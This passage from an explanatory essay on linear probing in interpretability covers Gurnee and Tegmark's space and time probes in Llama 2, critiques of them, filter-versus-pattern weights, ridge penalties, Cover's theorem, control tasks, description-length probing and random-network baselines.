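Some features are not sparse. Small probes did poorly at distinguishing true factual statements from false ones, and accuracy kept improving until the probe used about 1,024 neurons, when it reached 90%. Gurnee and colleagues suspected that even this larger probe had learned to detect unexpected words rather than falsehood. They were also unsure whether their findings would hold for continuous quantities, since all their labels were yes-or-no.

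### A map and a timeline in Llama 2

Places and dates are continuous quantities. Gurnee and Tegmark assembled six datasets of names and ran each name through the Llama 2 models, which have 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They saved the residual stream at the last token of each name and fitted a ridge regression at every layer:

$$\hat W=\arg\min_W\;\lVert Y-AW\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W\rVert^2.$$

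Each row of $A$ holds the activations for one name, and $Y$ holds the true dates or the true latitudes and longitudes. The second term penalises large weights to limit overfitting, and the researchers chose its strength $\lambda$ by cross-validation on the training data.

The table gives $R^2$ on test names at 60% of the models' depth. An $R^2$ of 1 is a perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The last two columns give the *proximity error* for the 70-billion-parameter model, which is the share of names whose predicted positions are closer to a given name's true position than that name's own prediction is. Random guessing would give 0.5. For the last column, the researchers left a whole country, state, borough, century, decade or year out of the training data and tested the probe on it.

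| Dataset | Names | $R^2$, 7B | $R^2$, 70B | Error, normal split | Error, block left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
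| News headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

Probe accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Nonlinear probes never raised $R^2$ by more than 0.02 and sometimes lowered it, so linear probes could extract nearly all the information that the nonlinear ones could.

### Coordinates or countries?

Gurnee and Tegmark saw that a good fit did not prove that the model contains a map. Suppose it represents only which country a place is in, with a separate direction for each country. A linear probe could then weight each direction by that country's average latitude:

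$$\text{predicted latitude}=\sum_c (\text{average latitude of } c)\times(\text{1 if the place is in } c,\text{ otherwise 0}).$$

The result would look like a map, but all the geography would come from the probe's labels.

This is why Gurnee and Tegmark left out whole blocks. Errors for places rose considerably but stayed below chance level. The probe usually put a missing country in the right direction relative to the others but at the wrong absolute position. They took this as weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates and that the probe memorises how to convert them to latitude and longitude. They conceded that a hierarchy of regions that cross national borders could produce the same result.

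They also left out whole types of entity when training the probes, to check whether the model represents the latitudes of cities and of lakes separately. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the error for world places rose only from 0.113 to 0.147. For songs, films and books it rose from 0.159 to 0.271, a much weaker result, although the predictions still put the works in roughly the right order.

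Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, reran the probes for world places and historical figures on static word vectors, a baseline that Gurnee and Tegmark had not tried. These vectors summarise which words a word tends to appear near, without processing context. Averaging the vectors of the words in each name gave an $R^2$ of 0.50–0.59 for coordinates and 0.42–0.57 for year of death. Vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which distinguish people or places with the same name, reached 0.79 and 0.80 respectively. Llama 2 7B scored about 0.89 and 0.82 on the same items.

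Llama was more precise about places, with a median error of 758 km against 2,448 km for the article vectors. But $R^2$ is a poor measure of that precision. Guessing the average position of a place's true country gives about 0.96, so a score near 0.9 mostly reflects getting the country right. When Barenholtz left out entire continents, every probe did worse than guessing the average of the missing coordinates.

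In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason for the success of word vectors. They show mathematically that simple correlations between words in the training text can give word vectors a geometry from which linear probes easily extract dates and positions, and they find similar geometry in larger language models.

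Llama may still have a map. After Barenholtz removed all linear information about countries from the activations, a new probe could still order places within a country moderately well, with correlations of about 0.5. The article vectors also had an advantage because each place was already identified, and Barenholtz did not test Llama 2 70B, which had given the best results in 2023. But the probe scores alone are no longer evidence for a world model over rich word associations.

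### Does the model use them?

To look for evidence that the model uses the information the probes found, Gurnee and Tegmark searched for neurons whose input or output weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe. They found individual neurons whose activations tracked location or date across several types of entity. They took a time neuron in layer 19 of Llama 2 7B and fixed its activation at various values while the model completed sentences about when a famous song, film and book were written. Changing this one neuron's activation changed the predicted decade in all three cases.

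They also set two space neurons and two time neurons to zero, one at a time, and listed the ten positions in Wikipedia text where the loss rose most. Some of the results make obvious sense. For one space neuron, most of the affected words were "Europe" or a region of it, as in a sentence about one of the continent's oldest cities. For the layer-19 time neuron, most were in song and album titles, which are less closely connected with dates. The ten largest increases also don't show a neuron's average importance.

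Gurnee and Tegmark called the existence of these neurons "very strong evidence" that the model uses spatial and temporal features. The experiment with three works supports a causal role for one time neuron, but the evidence that the model uses the map as a whole is much weaker, because they did not intervene on the full probe directions.

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, tried to supply the missing test two months later with smaller models. They used a probe to adjust GPT-Neo's activations for city names, then asked the model which country each city was in. Moving the activations towards the correct coordinates raised accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points, while moving them away lowered it by about 50 points, to almost zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that the gain was small because the model was already near its best. The drop is weaker evidence than it looks,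 because a large enough push in almost any direction can damage a network's output.

A more specific test would move a place to another location and check whether the answer changes to match. When they moved Tokyo towards Buenos Aires, the scores of South American countries rose and those of Asian countries fell, but not enough to change the predicted country. These scores also came from a separate classifier trained on the model's last layer, rather than from the model's own next-word predictions.

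Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, improved on the date probes using the same model, Llama 2 7B, and the same songs, films and books. Instead of fitting one straight line for the year, Modell estimated a curve through three dimensions of the residual stream, with one point for each year. Modell then added the vector for a chosen year at the last token of each of 1,400 titles and measured how likely the model was to give a release date within two years of the chosen year. Gurnee's 2025 work on counting, with other colleagues, also involves curved representations, and other researchers have run causal tests on directions for birth years.

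Steering raised this probability and, for most target years, hardly affected the model's ability to answer with a year at all. The effect was strongest around layers 8 and 14, fell sharply after layer 15 and had disappeared by layer 20. Yet probes could still extract release dates from the later layers about as well as before. By then, attention modules have probably copied the date from the title to the position where the model writes its answer, so changing it at the title no longer affects the answer.

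## What the mathematics of a linear fit allows

Modell's release dates show that a property can stay decodable at a place where changing it no longer affects the output. This can happen in an ordinary network. A linear fit selects weights that predict the label well. It can give a large weight to a neuron with no information about the label, and little or no weight to a neuron the network depends on.

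### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists encountered this problem earlier, because they often train linear classifiers on recordings from many sites in the brain. A site can have a large weight in such a classifier without being involved in the task. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) warned in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* that a surgeon who relied on these weights might cut the wrong tissue.

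Their simplest example carries over directly to artificial neurons. Suppose the activation of neuron 1 is the sum of a signal $s$, which is what the probe has to predict, and some unrelated noise $d$. Neuron 2 contains only the noise:

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d.$$

The best linear readout is $x_1 - x_2 = s$, with weights $w = (1, -1)$. It predicts the signal perfectly and gives both neurons weights of the same size, even though neuron 2 alone is useless for predicting $s$. Neuron 2 gets a weight of −1 because it measures the noise that the probe has to subtract from neuron 1.

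In a language model, the "noise" could be another feature. If neuron 1 responds to both past tense and formal writing, and neuron 2 only to formal writing, a tense probe will give them weights of equal size. Statisticians call a variable like neuron 2 a *suppressor*. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure depends on age, a model may still need the patient's age to interpret the reading.

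A suppressor can get the larger weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, two classes have different means on channel 1 but the same mean on channel 2, and the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated. The correlation with the label is 0.83 for channel 1 alone and 0.04 for channel 2 alone. The optimal classifier reaches a correlation of 0.92 by giving channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1.

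Haufe and colleagues therefore distinguish between a *filter*, the weights that extract a signal, and an *activation pattern*, which describes how strongly the signal appears in each channel. A probe direction is a filter. In the two-neuron example, the filter is $(1, -1)$ and the pattern is $(1, 0)$.

### Converting a filter into a pattern

To find the pattern $a$, we write the activations as $x = a\hat s + \varepsilon$, where $\hat s = w \cdot x$ is the probe's output, and require the remainder $\varepsilon$ to be uncorrelated with $\hat s$. This gives

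$$a = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x, \hat s)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)} = \frac{\Sigma_x w}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)},$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. If the signal and the noise have variances $\sigma_s^2$ and $\sigma_d^2$, then for the two neurons

$$\Sigma_x w = \begin{pmatrix} \sigma_s^2+\sigma_d^2 & \sigma_d^2 \\ \sigma_d^2 & \sigma_d^2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \sigma_s^2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

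Dividing by $\mathrm{Var}(\hat s) = \sigma_s^2$ gives $(1, 0)$, as it should. The formula also shows that we can interpret the weights directly when the neurons are uncorrelated and have equal variances, because the filter and pattern then point the same way. These conditions are rare in practice.

For a probe fitted by ordinary least squares, the pattern is proportional to each neuron's covariance with the label. With a yes-or-no label, it is also proportional to the difference between each neuron's mean activation in the two classes. A researcher could therefore compute the pattern, up to a constant factor, one neuron at a time without training a probe.

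Filters and patterns also differ in real language models. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) recorded activations while a model reasoned step by step. They trained probes to predict whether copying an activation into a run without written reasoning would produce the correct answer. The probes' weight vectors did not point along the difference between the two classes, because a classifier's weights also cancel noise. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore used the average activations of the two classes, not the probe weights, to build directions for changing the model's answers.

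Haufe and colleagues also tested whether penalizing the weights makes a filter resemble the true pattern, using 100 simulated data sets with 64 channels. The correlation between the filter and the true pattern was 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 with a penalty that favours zero weights and 0.76 with one that favours small weights. Every filter, with or without a penalty, had large weights in a corner of the simulated grid where there was no signal. Converting the filters to patterns raised the correlations to between 0.96 and 0.99.

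Even a sparse probe can include a suppressor among its few nonzero weights. Gurnee and colleagues largely avoided this error in their search for neurons because they shortlisted neurons by mean difference, which is zero for a pure suppressor.

A probe's weights also depend on the scale of the activations. If we multiply a neuron's activations by 1,000, an unpenalised probe makes the same predictions with a weight 1,000 times smaller. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) demonstrates the effect with simulated activations, where enlarging the values that contained the signal turned the probe's weight vector away from the signal's true direction.

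If tense is correlated with another feature in the data, the pattern for tense will include neurons that respond to the other feature. A pattern also shows only where a signal appears, not whether later layers use it.

### The weight on one direction

Correlations between neurons make a probe's weights hard to predict. The arithmetic is easier if we describe the activations by their *principal directions*, which are perpendicular directions along which the coordinates are uncorrelated across the data. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) uses this description to explain why a probe can give large weights to directions that the network doesn't use.

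Let $z_j$ be the coordinate of example $j$ along one principal direction and $f_j$ its label, both with the average subtracted. In ridge regression, which Gurnee and Tegmark used for places and dates, a penalty of strength $\lambda$ discourages large weights. Because the coordinates are uncorrelated, the terms that mix different directions add up to zero, and we can choose each weight $w$ separately by minimising

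$$\sum_j (w z_j - f_j)^2 + \lambda w^2.$$

The derivative is zero when $w\,(\lambda + \sum_j z_j^2) = \sum_j f_j z_j$. Dividing both sides by the number of examples $n$ turns the two sums into a variance and a covariance, so

$$w = \frac{\text{covariance}}{\text{variance} + \lambda/n}.$$

Without a penalty ($\lambda = 0$), the weight is the covariance divided by the variance, so a direction along which the activations barely vary can get a very large weight. The table compares a high-variance ("loud") direction with a low-variance ("quiet") one.

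| Direction | Variance | Covariance with label | Weight, no penalty | Weight, $\lambda/n = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loud | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.244 |
| Quiet | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 5 | 0.005 |

If the label has a variance of 1, the loud direction accounts for 25% of that variance and the quiet one for 0.25%. But the unpenalised probe gives the quiet direction 20 times as much weight as the loud one, so it points about 3 degrees from the quiet direction. The penalised probe points about 1 degree from the loud direction. The two probes are thus almost perpendicular, although they account for nearly the same share of the label's variance (25.3% and 25.0%).

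The quiet direction's covariance could easily be due to chance. If a direction is unrelated to the label, its sample covariance with the label is typically about $\sigma_v \sigma_f/\sqrt n$, where $\sigma_v$ and $\sigma_f$ are the standard deviations of the coordinate and the label. For the quiet direction this is $0.01/\sqrt n$, or 0.0005 with 400 examples. Dividing by the variance $\sigma_v^2$ gives a typical unpenalised weight of $\sigma_f/(\sigma_v\sqrt n)$, which grows without limit as the direction gets quieter.

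Testing on new inputs detects part of this problem, because accidental covariances do not recur. But as Emneby and colleagues point out, a covariance can be real and stable even when the network does not use the direction. Gurnee and Tegmark chose $\lambda$ by cross-validation, which selects the penalty that gives the best predictions, but not necessarily the one that finds the direction the network uses.

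As $\lambda$ becomes very large, the variance in the denominator ceases to matter and the weights become proportional to the covariances. The probe direction then approaches the activation pattern. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, describe the equivalent path for classifiers:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu.$$

Here $\Delta\mu$ is the mean difference, $\Sigma_W$ is the within-class covariance of the activations, averaged over the classes, and $I$ is the identity matrix. A small $\lambda$ gives a filter that corrects for the spread within the classes, and a large $\lambda$ gives the mean difference.

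The formula does not show which point on this path is best for finding what the network uses, because a later layer could ignore the high-variance direction and read the low-variance one with large weights. Emneby and colleagues argue only that there is no reason to expect an unpenalised probe to find the right direction. In their intervention tests, a moderate penalty did best.

### More dimensions than examples

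When there are fewer examples than dimensions, a linear probe can fit any labels at all, including ones assigned by coin flips. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, gives a formula for the number of ways to divide $n$ points in $d$ dimensions into two classes that a flat boundary through the origin can separate:

$$C(n,d) = 2\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{n-1}{i}.$$

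The points have to be in *general position*, which means that no $d$ or fewer of them are linearly dependent. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the formula by adding one point at a time. Suppose a boundary separates the existing points correctly and also passes through the new one. Then we can tilt it slightly to put the new point on either side, so one labelling of the old points becomes two. If no such boundary exists, the new point can only go on one side. Forcing the boundary through a given point removes one dimension, so there are $C(n,d-1)$ labellings that become two, and

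$$C(n+1,d) = C(n,d) + C(n,d-1).$$

If $n$ is at most $d$, the formula gives $2^n$, which is every possible labelling. This also follows directly, because fitting the labels exactly means solving $n$ independent equations, $w \cdot h_j = y_j$, with $d$ unknown weights, which is always possible when $n$ is at most $d$. At $n = 2d$, a linear boundary can separate exactly half of all labellings, such as 8 of the 16 labellings of four points in a plane. A probe with a constant $b$ has one extra dimension.

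The residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries, and Klerings and colleagues assembled 1,543 sentences to study tense. A linear probe with one weight per entry could fit any labelling of that many sentences, if their activations are in general position. There would also be at least 2,553 independent ways to change the weights without affecting the prediction for any of the sentences.

In this situation, the probe direction depends on both the data and the fitting procedure. Sadeghi and Becker note that as the penalty on a logistic probe shrinks to zero, its boundary approaches the one with the widest margin between the classes. Other procedures can produce different directions that fit the training labels equally well.

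Cover also showed that if the training set is no larger than the number of dimensions, the class of a new point in general position is always ambiguous. Some boundaries that fit the training data put the point in one class and some put it in the other, so perfect training accuracy gives no evidence about the point's class.

Accuracy on new inputs is much better evidence than accuracy on the inputs used to fit the probe, because a probe fitted to random labels would do no better than chance on new inputs. Klerings and colleagues used a separate test collection. But good accuracy on new inputs shows only that the activations have a stable relation to the label. That relation may come from the input rather than from anything the network learned, which is why probes can also succeed on untrained networks.

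### Information already in the input

Alain and Bengio had noted that a later layer cannot contain more information about a photograph than an earlier one. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, turned this point into a challenge to probing in general. They define the information that a representation $R$ contains about a label $T$ as their *mutual information*:

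$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R).$$

$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once we know the representation. A network computes $R$ from the sentence $S$ by a fixed rule. The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, says that such a computation can lose information about the label but never add any:

$$I(T;R) \le I(T;S).$$

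If different sentences always produce different representations, we can in principle recover each sentence from its representation, so BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues consider the assumption of distinct representations mild, because there are far more possible vectors than sentences. The amount of information would be the same even if the network had scrambled the sentence as thoroughly as a cipher, as long as the scrambling was reversible.

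In this framework, a probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and a more accurate probe gives a tighter one. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers who want to measure information should use the best probe available, however complex. But a perfect probe would only measure how well a sentence determines its labels, which is a fact about language, not BERT.

They also compared multilingual BERT with fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore context, in eleven languages. The estimated information about parts of speech was higher for BERT in only five languages. For the type of link between a word and its head, the estimate was higher for BERT in all eleven, but the largest difference, in English, was 12% of the total uncertainty.

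In several languages, the estimated information about parts of speech was lower for BERT than for fastText. The actual information cannot be lower, because BERT's vectors also identify the word. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the low estimates to the difficulty of fitting probes with limited data. Real probes therefore measure how easy the information is to extract. Pimentel and colleagues accept this as a reasonable goal for probing and call for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction, but do not provide one.

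Their theorem also limits what we can infer about a network's use of a property from the information in its representations. Under the same assumption, a representation has all the information about every property of the sentence, even if the network never uses that property.

### Causal graphs

In *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015) worked out which causal conclusions remain possible. They draw a causal arrow $A \to B$ when intervening on $A$ can change $B$. They then ask whether a variable is associated with the label on its own, and whether it improves decoding when added to all the other measured variables.

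For a property of the input, such as tense, the two-neuron example corresponds to the graph

$$\text{tense} \to x_1 \leftarrow x_2.$$

Neuron 2 improves decoding because it explains some of the variation in neuron 1, but tense has no effect on it. The opposite error arises in the graph

$$\text{tense} \to x_1 \to x_2.$$

Here tense does affect neuron 2, but neuron 2 adds nothing to decoding once we know neuron 1. A probe can therefore omit it.

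A label can also describe the network's output, such as whether a chatbot refuses a request. Suppose the probe does not include some earlier activation $u$ that influences both the refusal and neuron 1:

$$x_2 \to x_1 \leftarrow u \to \text{refusal}.$$

Both neurons help to predict refusal, since neuron 1 reflects $u$ and neuron 2 helps to remove the rest of neuron 1's variation. But changing either neuron would not affect refusal. In the graph $x_2 \to x_1 \to \text{refusal}$, neuron 2 does cause refusal, but it adds nothing to a probe that already includes neuron 1. So whether a variable helps decoding does not establish whether it is a cause.

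Combining the two kinds of association gives more information than either alone. The table applies the rules of Weichwald and colleagues to neurons.

| Associated with the label on its own | Helps decoding given the other neurons | If the label is a property of the input | If the label is the network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The label affects the neuron | The neuron may or may not be a cause |
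| Yes | No | The label affects the neuron only through other measured neurons | The neuron is not a direct cause |
| No | Yes | The label does not affect the neuron, which provides context | The neuron is not a cause, but provides context |
| No | No | The label does not affect the neuron | The neuron is not a cause |

The conclusions about inputs hold only if the researcher controls the property, for example by changing the tense of a sentence and nothing else. In ordinary text, tense correlates with genre and topic, either of which could produce the association. Even with a controlled input, the rules establish only that tense affects a neuron, not that the neuron affects the output.

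Weichwald and colleagues also assume *faithfulness*, which means that variables are independent only when the causal graph implies it. Neural networks can easily violate this assumption. If two neurons are exact copies and the output depends on both, neither improves decoding once we know the other. We would then wrongly conclude from the rules that neither is a direct cause.

### What a later layer could read

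A successful linear probe still shows that a later layer could extract the label with a weighted sum. Haufe and colleagues accept decoding accuracy as evidence that a brain region contains information about a task, though they reject the usual interpretation of the weights. Pimentel and colleagues prefer complex probes but grant that simple ones may show whether information is in a form that later computations can easily use.

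For this purpose, a filter is the right thing to look for. In the two-neuron example, a row of MLP weights $(1, -1)$ would recover the signal exactly, while a row equal to the pattern, $(1, 0)$, would return the signal plus the noise.

In a network that uses the row $(1, -1)$, neuron 2 has a causal role even though it has no information about the label. Setting its activation to zero would put the noise back into the result. But another network with the same activations might use the row $(0, 1)$, which returns only the noise. Its output would not depend on the signal, even though a probe on the two neurons would still predict the signal perfectly.

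## Experiments that test the probe itself

A probe can score well for reasons that have little to do with what the network learned. The probe may have memorised the labels, or the activations may preserve information from the input that even a network with random weights would pass on. Most controls for these cases compare the probe's score with its score on random labels or on a random network.

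### Random labels for words

Most English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe for parts of speech could do well by recognising each word and memorising its usual tag. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) uses a *control task* to measure how much a probe can memorise. The task assigns each word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn from the 45 real ones. If "ran" gets tag 10, the correct answer is 10 wherever "ran" occurs. ELMo, the network under study, could not have learned anything about these tags in training, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

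Hewitt and Liang also made a control task for syntax. In the real task, the probe had to find each word's head. For the control, they randomly chose whether each word in the vocabulary would always attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The table shows results for ELMo's first layer. The bilinear probe extends a linear probe to pairs of words, and the MLP probes have one hidden layer.

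| Task | Probe | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | MLP, 1,000 hidden neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | MLP, 10 hidden neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Head of each word | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Head of each word | MLP, 1,000 hidden neurons | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

On part-of-speech tagging, the large MLP beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on real labels and by more than 21 points on random ones. The MLP's high accuracy on real labels is therefore weaker evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech. But the linear probe also got 71% of the random labels right, so keeping a probe linear doesn't prevent memorisation.

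The probes also made different mistakes. The MLP often tagged singular names ending in "s", such as "Operations" in a company's name, as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it detected proper nouns and plural endings separately and then combined them itself. Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang prefer to compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on skill as well as materials.

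Layers can rank differently on selectivity than on accuracy. A linear probe for parts of speech reached 97.2% accuracy on ELMo's first layer, 96.6% on its second and 96.3% on an untrained recurrent layer that received ELMo's word vectors. On accuracy alone, the second layer seems hardly better than the untrained one. But its selectivity was 31.4, compared with 26.0 for the first layer and 20.6 for the untrained one. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is harder to extract from the second layer, so the probe has to rely on what ELMo has learned from context. This is plausible, but it implies that selectivity can rise simply because a layer has lost information about word identity.

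### Counting bits instead of errors

Selectivity depends heavily on the size of the probe, so researchers have to search for a good setting. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes measuring how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy.

Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels. She wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability of $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of 0.5 and about 0.014 bits for 0.99. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to convey it.

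In the *online code*, Alice sends a small first block of labels uncompressed. Alice and Bob then train identical probes on this block, and Alice uses the probe's predictions to compress the next, larger block. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat the process until Bob has all the labels. The total length is

$$L = n_1\log_2 K+\sum_{b=2}^{S}\;\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{block } b}-\log_2 q_{b-1}(y_j\mid h_j),$$

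where $K$ is the number of possible labels, $n_1$ the number of labels in the first block and $S$ the number of blocks. Alice compresses block $b$ with the probe $q_{b-1}$, which has seen only the earlier blocks. If the activations make the rule easy to learn, the probe predicts well after a few examples and the code is short. If it has to memorise every word separately, each new word is expensive. Voita and Titov also tried a *variational code*, in which Alice sends the probe's weights directly, with only as much precision as they need.

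They repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a large MLP. On ELMo's word vectors, before the model processes context, the probe was more accurate on random labels (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%). But the online code was much longer for the random labels (302 kilobits) than for the real ones (173 kilobits). Across ten probe settings, accuracy was higher on the random labels in eight, while the code was shorter for the real labels in all ten.

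The method also distinguishes trained networks from random ones more clearly than accuracy does. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's word vectors and replaced all the weights above them with random ones. Part-of-speech accuracy at the first layer fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the online code grew from 192 to 294 kilobits. With the word vectors alone, the code was 462 kilobits long. So random mixing of context accounted for about 60% of the reduction from 462 to 192 kilobits, and training for the rest.

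Description length is a reasonable candidate for the definition of ease of extraction that Pimentel and colleagues had called for. But it depends on the family of probes that Alice and Bob agree to use, and the variational and online codes can rank two networks differently. When the task was to decide whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the second layer of the random network had a slightly shorter variational code than that of the trained network, but a longer online code.

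### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists placed a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis did not correct for the number of places it tested in the brain, so it found some whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that AI research has a similar problem, since probes and several other methods produce plausible findings even for networks with random weights.

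They propose a significance test. The researcher trains a probe on the real network, records its score $T_{\text{obs}}$, and then repeats the whole procedure on $B$ networks with the same architecture and random weights. The p-value is

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b: T_{\text{null}}^{(b)}\ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1},$$

where the numerator counts the random networks that scored at least as well as the real one. Méloux and colleagues used 20 random networks, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/21, or about 0.048. To pass the usual 5% threshold, the trained network had to beat all 20.

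For sentiment in film reviews, linear probes on every layer of BERT-base did far better than random guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on networks with random weights. A random network still gives each word its own vector, so a probe can presumably learn that "terrible" signals a negative review. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on random networks. Méloux and colleagues also repeated Gurnee and Tegmark's probe for the locations of places around the world on a small Pythia model, keeping the trained word embeddings and randomising only the later layers. Probes on the trained model's final layers clearly beat this baseline, although the embeddings alone contained some geographic information.

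BERT may still have learned something about sentiment despite this result, because the experiment used only 1,000 sentences and the trained network's advantage grew in the later layers. The baseline also has to fit the claim. Randomising the whole network tests whether training in general had an effect, while keeping the trained embeddings and randomising the rest tests whether training the later layers did. Méloux and colleagues call correcting such false positives "a very low bar".

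### Random features and reverse predictivity

Probes work on random networks because a weighted sum of enough random nonlinear functions of an input can approximate almost any smooth function of that input. Cover's result explains how a probe can fit arbitrary labels when it has few training examples, but a probe on random features can also be accurate on new inputs.

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, examined how many features a linear probe needs to decode a quantity from an untrained network. In a simulation, they passed the two coordinates of a point in a square through 256 random cosine functions and fed the results to a small MLP. With random weights, a linear probe on about 100 of the MLP's output features already recovered the coordinates almost perfectly ($R^2$ near 1), and the same probe on a trained MLP could do no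 better.

The two networks differed in how much of their activity the coordinates explained. The usual, forward probe predicts the factors $z$ from the activations $h$. *Reverse predictivity* is the share of the variance of the activations that a linear regression on the factors can explain:

$$R^2_{\text{rev}}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-Wz-\mu\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\mathbb{E}[h]\rVert^2}.$$

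Here $W$ and $\mu$ are the fitted weights and constants. Suppose a layer has ten uncorrelated activations with equal variance, and one of them equals $z$. The forward $R^2$ is then 1, but the reverse $R^2$ is only 0.1.

The table gives the results of Kutluozen and colleagues for MLPs with 1,024 output features. They trained the MLPs to produce the coordinates through a linear readout, with or without weight decay (a penalty on large weights).

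| Network | Forward $R^2$ | Reverse $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | about 1 | about 0.2 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.000 | 0.784 |
| Trained with weight decay | 1.000 | 0.994 |

With weight decay, the points from the square lay on a plane in activation space. In the random network they lay on a curved surface, and the probe did not detect the curvature. Weight decay probably matters because a readout needs large weights to extract a coordinate from a low-variance direction, so penalising those weights favours putting the coordinates in high-variance directions.

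Kutluozen and colleagues then applied the measure to DINOv3, a vision transformer trained on images without labels. They generated 10,000 pictures in each of two visual styles, all containing four people and two animals, and trained probes to predict the figures' twelve coordinates. The forward $R^2$ was 0.88 for the trained network and 0.33 for a random one. When they chose the regression penalty by cross-validation instead of fixing it in advance, the random network's score doubled to 0.66. A random baseline can therefore look weak just because the probe's settings don't suit it.

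The reverse $R^2$ was 0.18 for the trained network and 0.02 for the random one. A linear function of twelve factors has at most twelve dimensions, so the factors cannot explain more variance than the top twelve principal directions contain. In one of the visual styles, the factors explained 35% of this maximum in the trained network and 5% in the random one. The top 17 principal directions of the trained network also contained 90% of the variance predictable from the factors, while in random networks it took 55 to 59 directions to reach 90%.

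Another test checked whether a probe trained on one style worked on the other. The correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the trained DINOv3 and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the random network. The correlation was still higher for the trained network, but its directions were only partly stable across styles.

All six vision transformers in the study had a higher reverse $R^2$ than their random counterparts on these pictures, and DINOv3 and CLIP also did on photographs of celebrities. On two standard sets of test images, however, the trained network had a lower reverse $R^2$ than the random one, even though the factors could be decoded from it more accurately. The random networks' activations varied along only a few directions on those images, so the factors could more easily explain a large share of the variance. In the DINOv3 family, larger models had a higher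 forward $R^2$ (0.914 for the largest against 0.855 for the smallest) but a lower reverse $R^2$ (0.169 against 0.257).

Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that the representations in trained vision models fall between a rich set of random features and a representation whose main directions are the probed factors. They did not test language models, though they suggest applying the method to published probes for space and time.

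A factor can be important even if its reverse $R^2$ is low. A general-purpose network has to represent many other things, and later layers may still rely on low-variance directions. Reverse $R^2$ is also lower for factors that lie on a curve, as the days of the week do in some language models.

### Information the task does not need

The controls so far separate structure the network learned from structure that comes with the probe or the architecture. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (*Probing the Probing Paradigm*, 2020) tested whether a property can be decoded from a network even when it is useless for the network's task.

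Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For one group of networks, they selected nearly 70,000 sentence pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it could not help these networks do the task. The researchers trained a second group on ordinary samples of the same size, then probed both groups for tense using a separate set of sentences. They did the same with the grammatical number of the subject and of the object.

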